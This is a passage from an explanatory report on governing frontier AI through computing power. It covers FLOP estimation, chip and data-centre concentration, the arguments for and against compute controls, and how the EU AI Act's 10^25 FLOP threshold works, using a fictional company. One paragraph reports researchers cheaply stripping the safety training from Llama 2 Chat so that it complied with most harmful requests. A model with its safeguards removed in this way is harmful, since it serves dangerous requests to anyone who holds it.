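# Governing frontier AI through computing power: thresholds, chips, data centres and the EU's AI Gigafactories

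## Training compute and how it is measured

Compute, short for computing power, is the capacity to carry out the arithmetic that artificial intelligence (AI) models need, both when developers build them and when people use them. Compute governance is the attempt to monitor, steer or restrict AI through that capacity. For example, the United States limits sales of AI chips to China. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, and the EU also plans to back a number of very large data centres, the AI Gigafactories. Outsiders can rarely measure the quantities involved directly, so they rely on estimates, which are rougher than a figure such as 10^25 in a statute would suggest. Many public estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres.

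### From arithmetic to a trained model

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. These numbers start out random, so the model's output is noise until a training run sets them. To train a language model, software feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each next token. The software compares the prediction with the actual token, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this, batch by batch, for trillions of tokens. This long first stage is called pretraining. Developers usually follow it with further training on narrower material, such as example answers or tasks with a checkable result.

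Nearly all of the work in training an AI model consists of multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" refers to the way computers store numbers with a fractional part). A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. The distinction matters because some policies use total FLOP and others use FLOP/s.

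An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of these simple operations in parallel. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. Its rated peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the peak is about half that, or 10^15 FLOP/s. This follows the rough rule in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* that halving the precision makes a chip about twice as fast.

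Chips vary widely in performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These ratios are based on published specifications, and chips with equal ratings can perform differently in practice.

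Training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, takes far more computing power than one chip can provide. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would have needed some 400,000 years to do this. A single H100 at its full 16-bit speed would have needed about 16,000. Developers therefore divide the work among many thousands of chips. Each chip handles part of the model or part of the data, and the chips have to pool their results repeatedly to keep the whole model consistent from one step to the next. If the links between them are slow, expensive hardware sits idle.

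That is why engineers pack AI chips so tightly. A standard Nvidia rack, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. A cluster is a set of chips with links fast enough for a single training run. The cluster used to train Grok 4 was equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Running the finished model is called inference. The model makes predictions as it does in training, but its parameters stay fixed, and each user's request is independent of the others. A company can therefore spread inference over many sites with no fast connection between them, which it cannot easily do with a large training run. Each answer takes little compute, but there are a great many answers, and the newer "reasoning" models use more compute on each because they produce long intermediate working first.

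The same chips can be used for both training and inference, so the number of chips in a building sets an upper limit on the training that could happen there but is weak evidence of how much does happen. A company's total stock of chips does not show the size of its largest training run either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but these were divided among research, training and inference.

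### Two ways to estimate a training run

When a developer publishes its training compute, there is nothing to estimate. Otherwise there are two standard methods, both of them set out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, another 4. If the developer runs through the same data several times, each pass counts. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens the sum is:

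6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

These numbers are realistic. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, is about this size, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the same method. The formula also shows that training takes far more compute than answering a single query. A thousand-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 running at its 16-bit peak could perform in less than a second. The training run uses as much compute as about 45 billion such answers.

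"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 50 billion at a time takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. An outsider who knows only the total parameter count would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 20.

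The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the rated peak that the chips actually reach. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation, with 16-bit numbers:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI prefers the first method where the details allow it, because the second usually involves guessing utilisation. Large distributed runs typically reach 30–50% of the chips' peak speed because the chips spend time waiting for memory and the network. In the example, 30% would give 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and 50% would give 5.2 × 10^25, which is a tolerable range. A wrong assumption about number format can cause a larger error. If the developer used 8-bit numbers and the analyst assumed 16-bit, the true figure is about 8 × 10^25, double the estimate. MedBERT's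 developers did not say how they had used the chip's faster modes, so the estimate for that older medical language model could be off by a factor of four.

Epoch AI counts each operation as one FLOP, whether it is 8-bit or 32-bit. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can finish the same training run on the same chips in roughly half the time, with no change in the training compute measured in FLOP.

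Epoch AI gives 90% confidence ranges for its estimates of training compute. The range extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for the best-documented estimates, a factor of 10 for middling ones, and a factor of about 31 for those based on guesses about hardware and training time. A well-documented estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models as probably at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 as probably below it but too uncertain to rule out. Developers can estimate their own compute much more precisely because they know their chip-hours, but anyone checking on them from outside has to work with these wide ranges.

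### Why compute came to stand for capability

Training compute became important because of a pattern that researchers found around 2020. As they trained larger language models on more text, the models' error in predicting the next token fell smoothly, by a roughly constant proportion for each tenfold increase in compute. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could train a few small models and use the results to forecast a much larger model's error before paying to train it. Lower prediction error tended to go with better performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning, though less neatly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites this work in stating that general performance "predictably improves as more compute is applied". Training compute appealed to regulators because it was available before training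 began and gave some idea of how capable the model would be.

The relationship between training compute and capability was close enough that Epoch AI has used test scores to estimate the compute behind models whose developers disclosed almost nothing, by comparing them with models whose compute was known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But it had to restrict the comparison to models of similar algorithmic efficiency, meaning models that got similar capability out of a given amount of compute. It did not try the method on reasoning models, because they also use extra compute when they answer. Grok 4 also suggests that the relationship has limits. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model had received, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's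 *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

### How much compute there is, and where

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but a larger run has very likely taken place. The leading companies no longer publish such numbers, and the best available figure for 2026 is a commentator's guess. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest runs at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. This guess is, if anything, low, since one year of growth at the recent rate would take Grok 4's figure to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

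According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, and has risen about 10,000-fold in all. This growth comes from faster chips, longer runs and more chips per run. Individual chips have become about 1.6 times faster each year, and Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. The rest of the growth implies that the number of chips per run has, very roughly, doubled each year.

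Developers will soon be unable to increase training compute by lengthening runs, because runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, and on current trends they will reach that length around 2027. They would then need to add chips even faster or accept slower growth in compute. Models also quickly surpass any fixed compute threshold. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's extrapolation gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

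Data centres have grown to match. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The five largest known sites, from Epoch AI's estimates, are these:

| Data centre | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
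| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's latest chips. All five sites are in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The cluster that trained Grok 4 and the larger class of planned EU Gigafactory are about the same size as Horinger. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one 90-day training run, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the run would use about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the training compute of Grok 4.

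The commonly cited national shares of the world's AI supercomputing capacity are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), from the AI policy think tank The Future Society, gives the US roughly 75%, China 15% and the EU around 5%. The US and Chinese figures match those Epoch AI reported for May 2025 from a database of large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that this database covered only 10–20% of world capacity, although the database's compilers thought the distribution broadly representative.

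Epoch AI has since tried another method, based on customs records. According to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Compute Forecast*, the background to a scenario about Europe's future, assumes a larger US share. It adopts the AI Futures Project forecasting group's assumption of 87% for the US, 11% for China and about 2% for everyone else in 2026.

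The United States leads under every method of measurement. Europe's share is much less certain, but it is small under all of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put worldwide deliveries at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. Five per cent of that is 750,000, about half the capacity now installed at Colossus 2 alone. Under the scenario's assumption, Europe and the rest of the world outside the US and China would have 300,000 between them.

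## The case for governing AI through computing power

To build a frontier model, a developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. A government that wants to influence the result needs some control over at least one of the four, and Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best candidate. Later writers, including sceptics, still cite their February 2024 paper as the main statement of the case. It has nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time. They did not all favour the same policies, and they describe many of those they list as ideas to explore. They share the claim that compute has physical and economic properties that make it easy to control, and that the other inputs mostly lack these properties.

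### Compute against the other inputs

An input is detectable if outsiders can find it, excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and quantifiable if someone can measure how much of it there is. The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, meaning that only a few companies can make the thing. Sastry and colleagues rate each input on all four, and add the finished model for comparison:

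| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the authors' judgements and they measured nothing to arrive at them, but the reasons behind the first column are solid.

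Compute is detectable because a large cluster is a large industrial plant. It fills a building the size of several football fields, needs heavy cooling and a big grid connection, and has to go through permitting. By contrast, a dataset or a training method fits on a drive. This part of the argument has become stronger since early 2024, when an AI supercomputer drew dozens of megawatts at most. Colossus 2 now has more than 1,200 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. However, a satellite image shows the building but not the work inside it, and most large data centres do ordinary computing. An owner could also put chips underground or inside some other industrial site, at extra cost. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which repeats the case for compute, adds that AI chips may sit in sensitive military facilities. Outside inspectors would probably have difficulty getting access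 to them there.

Computing power is excludable because a chip can do only so much work at a time. If one company is using it, another cannot, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. People without chips have to buy or rent them from someone who can refuse. By contrast, anyone can copy a published research paper at almost no cost, and the copies survive if the author takes the original down. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

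Chips are also easy to count, and each has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Research talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field, and a government that tried to ration scientists would soon come into conflict with freedom of association. Public estimates of training compute are rough because outsiders lack the records, but cloud providers usually bill by the chip-hour, so anyone with the legal power to obtain billing records can measure the compute used.

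### Who makes the chips, and who owns them

Each step in making an AI chip takes so much capital and accumulated expertise that few companies have survived. Newcomers cannot add supply quickly, because a new chip factory takes years and many billions of dollars to build.

The chip supply chain is narrowest near its start. A factory makes a chip by using light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. These machines took decades to develop. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts think a manufacturer could produce high-end chips by other means, though with a significant loss of efficiency.

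Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, including those in cars and washing machines, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. For the more advanced production processes alone, Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in a single quarter, but from a low base.

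An AI chip also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, a design called high-bandwidth memory. Three companies receive nearly all the revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) (figures are rounded). SK hynix's lead over Samsung was about 17 percentage points, down from 37 a quarter earlier. Market shares can change quickly, but the number of suppliers matters more to a government that wants to control this step, and that has stayed at three.

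Nvidia leads chip design by a wide margin. It supplied about 65.5% of the AI computing capacity that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google's chips made up about 22%, AMD's and Amazon's 5% each, and Huawei's 3%. The older figure of "over 90%" for Nvidia, which Sastry and colleagues use, covers only graphics processors and leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the difference between the two figures does not show that Nvidia has lost ground.

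Most of the finished chips go to a few American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Spending on cloud infrastructure is similarly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of the worldwide total in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), but this is a less useful guide because it includes unrelated services such as payroll and video streaming. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent it from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

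The line between cloud provider and AI developer is getting less clear. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Haranas (2026) notes in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that SpaceX and Anthropic have both entered the top ten in cloud infrastructure for the first time. A law requiring cloud providers to report on their customers would therefore make some companies report on their closest competitors.

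The supply chain for AI chips is thus narrow enough to support the argument. It is also geographically concentrated, because most of the important companies fall under the jurisdiction of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. The United States already uses this position to restrict exports to China.

### Acting before the model exists

Most product law deals with harmful use. Regulators take unsafe goods off the market, and courts make manufacturers pay for the damage those goods cause. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI, but give two reasons why they would come too late for the worst risks.

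Nobody can reliably find every copy of a model. Training takes a huge cluster of chips for months, but a single copy of the finished model runs on a few dozen chips or fewer. Because a model is a file, anyone can download it if the developer publishes its weights (the trained parameters). If the developer keeps the weights secret, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may steal them. Anyone with a copy can then change it cheaply. In 2023, researchers spent $200 and used a single graphics processor to strip the safety training out of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released openly. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

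The other reason is that a small deployment can do great damage. A model could do this by designing a new pathogen once, for one user, because the design can then spread without the model. A regulator that watched only models that run power stations or serve millions of people could miss such a model. A developer could also cause harm with a model that it uses only internally, before any rule on products applies.

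Training is the last stage at which a frontier model depends on large, easily located computing facilities. Regulating computing power follows the same logic as the international treaty on chemical weapons, which controls the ingredients as well as the weapons.

This works only if dangerous models are the ones that take a lot of compute to train, which critics of compute thresholds dispute. Even then, the control is temporary, because better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of any given capability every year. Sastry and colleagues accept this, but argue that frontier models remain expensive to train, so a regulator who watches compute would still see the most capable models first, while gradually losing control over less capable ones. On this view, compute policy affects when a capability becomes widely available and to whom, which is a more modest and more believable claim than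 that it can stop dangerous AI. Under this approach, governments should use the delay to prepare defences, for example against AI-designed viruses.

### What governments could do with it

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible policies by purpose: visibility (knowing who is developing powerful AI), allocation (influencing who gets compute) and enforcement (preventing or punishing forbidden training runs).

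The simplest policy for visibility is to require reports of large training runs. A cloud provider can already use its billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. If that maximum exceeds a legal threshold, the provider verifies the customer's identity (a know-your-customer check) and notifies the regulator. It does not have to read the customer's code or data. It can even distinguish training from inference to some extent from outside, because a cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly works on data stored locally. Developers that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, would have to report on themselves. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, included reporting duties for both cloud providers and developers.

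Mild forms of allocation are already common. Governments buy compute for researchers who cannot afford it, as the United States does through a pilot programme called the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, and the EU's AI Gigafactories are another example. A much stronger form is the "compute reserve", in which a government, or a group of them, would buy most of the world's leading AI chips at market price and then sell or lease them at a pace of its choosing. If the reserve's managers thought AI was advancing too fast for society to adapt, they might fill only half of each order from the past six months and hold back the other half for at least six more. The stored chips could meanwhile earn some money on graphics work or low-risk AI projects. The advantage over a simple quota on chip production is that manufacturers still sell everything they make and keep investing in factories.

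The paper lists the drawbacks of a reserve: large capital costs, higher chip prices, chips that lose value in storage, and more control over a whole technical field than societies usually give officials. The capital cost has since grown enough to nearly rule the idea out. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI alone plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A reserve that bought most of the leading chips would need hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

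The enforcement policy closest to existing practice is conditional access. A developer that wanted to rent large amounts of compute would first have to show the cloud provider that its model had passed an audit, and the provider could cut it off if it later broke the rules. Cloud companies already have the technical means to do this. But they earn money from each customer they approve, so the regulator should write the conditions and leave only the execution to them. As the ownership figures show, the policy would bind OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute, far more than Google, Meta or SpaceX, which can train on their own chips. Closing this gap would take rules that apply directly to data centre owners. Sastry and colleagues also discuss building limits into the hardware, such as chips that cannot be linked in large numbers or controls that let a training run start only when several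 parties approve it, but they call these ideas "highly speculative".

The reporting duty is the most useful of the three policies for its cost. It uses records that companies already keep, and a conditional-access rule would be hard to apply without first knowing who was training which models.

### How far the comparison with uranium goes

People who favour compute governance often compare AI chips with nuclear material. A uranium programme turns ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, then enriches it, usually in centrifuges, for use in a reactor or a bomb. An AI programme turns raw materials into chips, then uses the chips to turn data into a model. Both processes are slow and expensive, can serve peaceful or harmful ends, and involve a quantity that inspectors can measure. Sastry and colleagues point out that the comparison is inexact, because chips are the processing equipment, not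 the material being processed. A chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

The comparison holds best for record-keeping. Governments and international inspectors track uranium from the mine onward with serial numbers, seals, cameras and visits, and AI chips could be tracked in a similar way from the factory to the data centre. Chips would be easier in one respect, because some steps in their supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59. Tracking has also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons over many decades. Few countries have acquired them and no terrorist group has used one, although North Korea built its arsenal partly through smuggling networks.

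AI chips are harder to detect than uranium, which is radioactive. Detectors at a port can pick up uranium, and inspectors can check a sample against the declared figures, but chips give off no radiation. Instructions for building a bomb are also of little use without the enriched material, whereas anyone who obtains a stolen or published model has the full result of its training run. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Sastry and colleagues quote as a contrary view, wrote in 2023 that AI is far harder to verify than a warhead because "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual". That overstates the difficulty for frontier models, which still need physical data centres, but it is right about models that have already been trained.

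Nuclear inspectors think in terms of breakout time, the minimum a country would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. The equivalent for AI is so short that monthly inspections could miss an entire training run. Colossus 2, for example, could match the training compute of Grok 4 in about ten days.

The main difference is that AI chips are ordinary business assets, whereas highly enriched uranium has so few civilian uses that an unexplained stock of it is alarming in itself. The five largest chip designers shipped the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s in the last three months of 2025, and most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI. Its median estimates for the five leading American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly two-fifths of what chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A government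 could therefore use nuclear-style accounting to find out where the chips are, but not which of their owners to worry about. Heavy restrictions on possession, which are normal for weapons material, would fall mostly on people doing nothing dangerous.

### Power, privacy and harmless users

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says "There is no frontier AI without frontier compute" and agrees that compute's properties make it suitable for control. But it argues that this control is a poor basis for domestic regulation because governments have used it to "deny outright advanced AI capabilities to American adversaries". The objection is persuasive against policies that withhold chips, since a domestic regulator normally wants companies to build their products safely, not to stop building them. It is much weaker against a reporting duty, which doesn't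 deny anyone access to compute.

A broader worry is that compute governance concentrates power. Whoever decides who may use large amounts of compute controls an increasingly important economic and political resource, and may use it to favour friends or silence opponents. Companies may also capture the regulator and use the rules against smaller rivals. Sastry and colleagues attribute this objection to Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, and do not try to explain it away. Three of those colleagues, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), are blunter in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. They describe compute governance as a "double-edged sword" that could "entrench authoritarian regimes", and remark that "some things are better ungoverned".

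Monitoring computation also raises privacy concerns, because people do so much on computers that it can expose almost anything about them. According to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), writers on AI ethics commonly defend a right to "access and build AI systems without government oversight". Monitoring could expose company secrets too. A developer's training plans are valuable to competitors and foreign governments, so a regulator that held every developer's plans would be an attractive target for spies.

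Governing compute also burdens harmless users. Digital business has grown quickly in part because people can usually run a program without asking permission, and even light checks slow them down. A threshold that affects only the largest companies today will affect a growing number of ordinary companies as they use more compute.

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails in response. Governments should:

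- leave small-scale computing and non-AI chips alone
- use methods that reveal as little as possible
- reserve advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards
- review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year
- write legal safeguards into the rules, such as judicial review, public reports and protection for whistleblowers

The first guardrail addresses much of the privacy concern. In 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules that cover only these would leave phones, laptops and office servers untouched. Their share has surely risen since, but they are still a tiny fraction of all chips. Cost narrows the scope further. The 2023 executive order proposed identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations. The paper puts the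 cost of that much compute at a cautious $100 million or more, though its stated assumptions (H100s at 30% utilisation and about $5.60 an hour) imply about $520 million. No individual or university laboratory spends that much, so for now the privacy of ordinary people is a weak argument against reporting duties at this level.

This objection may not stay weak. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller customers, and reviewing it annually only forces the regulator to choose between two problems. If the regulator raises the threshold, it loses sight of models that are more capable every year, since developers also get more out of the same compute. If it leaves the threshold where it is, it ends up supervising companies that nobody meant to supervise. The choice would become harder still if developers learned to train large models across many scattered machines. *Towards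 Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* observes that privacy-friendly oversight was possible because compute was concentrated in big clusters.

Better technology may ease the conflict over commercial secrets. In principle, a chip or a cloud provider could reliably confirm to the regulator that a run complied and keep everything else private. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the available techniques and concludes that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension". Each method trades off some privacy against some verification. A simple report of chip-hours reveals little but also verifies little, so a regulator that wanted to know what a run was for would have to inspect it more closely.

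The strongest remaining objection is that governing compute could concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that control over computation was "fairly widely distributed". That is true of computing in general, but five companies now own 71% of AI compute. Defenders of regulation can fairly reply that the alternative to government control is therefore control by a few firms, with no vote and no appeal. Yet most of the proposed policies would leave the firms' share unchanged and give power to a government that depends on those same firms to count chip-hours and cut off customers. Limiting the controls to catastrophic harms does not help much either, because the government, whose power is in question, would decide which harms count. Courts and public reports offer real protection in countries where they work, but not under an authoritarian government, which would have every reason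 to adopt the monitoring without the safeguards.

They also offer nothing to people outside the country that makes the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports complaints about "AI protectionism" and American dominance. It also relays a warning that countries in the "Compute South", whose data centres are better suited to running models than to training them, have less influence over how AI develops, and that those in the "Compute Desert" have hardly any prospect of using compute to influence it. Sastry and colleagues suggest setting aside subsidised computing capacity for poorer countries. Researchers there could then use it, but others would still decide how much they get and when it stops.

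## How training-compute thresholds work in law

Since 2023, lawmakers in the EU, Washington, California and New York have all written much the same rule, which places extra duties on the developer of any model that took more than a set number of FLOP to train. This number is called a training-compute threshold. A model above the threshold may well be harmless, but its developer must still test it and report on it, because otherwise nobody outside the company would know whether it was.

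### The case for a crude filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of these thresholds. They begin by conceding that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk", because it is linked to risk only through prediction error and capability, and each link is imperfect.

Proponents favour training compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it easily before training and a cloud provider can confirm it. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a developer can adjust a model's score on one benchmark without changing the model much. Reducing compute to stay below a threshold makes the model worse if the training methods stay the same.

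The threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million. They assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call "rather optimistic". The assumptions of Sastry and colleagues imply costs more than seven times as high. On either estimate, a university group will not cross 10^26 by accident. This protection weakens as chips get cheaper, and the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

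Because the measure is crude, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying a regulator and running tests. The test results should determine which safeguards the model needs. For example, a developer might have to guard its weights closely at first but could loosen security if the tests found nothing worrying. They add that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. The EU already regulates online platforms in a similar way. Any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it creates, even if no one has shown that it does harm.

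Heim and Koessler would not base most other AI rules on training compute. A hiring tool trained with little compute can still discriminate, and a small model can still infringe copyright.

### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold for the lower tier at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the tier even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers in the lower tier must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

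The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish from outside, so the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*).

An imagined company, Larch, shows how this works. Larch is a Rotterdam start-up that plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, pretraining will take:

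6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. Larch used one of its older models, with 100 billion parameters, to generate 4 trillion tokens and kept the best quarter. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so this took another 8 × 10^23 FLOP. All of it counts, including the compute for the discarded tokens, because Larch had to generate them to select the best quarter. This brings the running total to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

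As a general rule, the guidelines count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, whatever number format the chips used. They exclude several things:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- experiments that taught the staff something but left nothing in the model
- training of helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during later training
- synthetic data that anyone can download
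- training of a "parent" model from which the new one is distilled

The last exclusion matters most. If Larch distilled its model from one that took 10^26 FLOP to train, it would not have to count any of that compute. It would count the compute used for its own training run and, if it kept the parent model's outputs private, the compute used to generate those outputs.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, which is less than the Commission counts. They argue that the scaling research describes pretraining, and that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. The Commission's broader count suits current models better, because reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining, and a developer can now use a great deal of compute at that stage.

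### Notification, and how to contest it

Larch must estimate its training compute before the large pretraining run begins. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, in Larch's own best judgement. With an estimate of 9.2 × 10^24, Larch does not have to notify anyone, though the true figure could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25. It must keep monitoring its compute use.

Four months later, Larch decides to add a long stage of reinforcement learning, which will take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This raises the expected total to 1.07 × 10^25, just above the 10^25 threshold. Under Heim and Koessler's method, the total would still be 8.4 × 10^24, and Larch would not have to notify the Commission. As it is, Larch must do so within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. It reports 1.1 × 10^25, since the guidelines ask for two significant figures, and explains how it made the estimate.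 The Commission therefore learns of the model before training is finished. If Larch failed to notify it, the Commission could classify the model anyway and fine the company.

When Larch notifies the Commission, it can argue that the model should, "exceptionally", not count as a systemic risk, but it carries the burden of proof. Its best argument is that the model is far from the most advanced, which it would support with benchmark scores or forecasts. It has a good case, because the largest training runs of 2026 probably used more than a hundred times as much compute, and the Commission has undertaken to consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. Larch cannot argue that filters have made the model safe, because the Commission treats filters as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

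Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. If the Commission agrees with Larch, the duties end when it informs the company, though Larch must notify again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission disagrees, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. A small company would therefore have to start work on all the duties while also paying people to contest the classification.

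### Below the line

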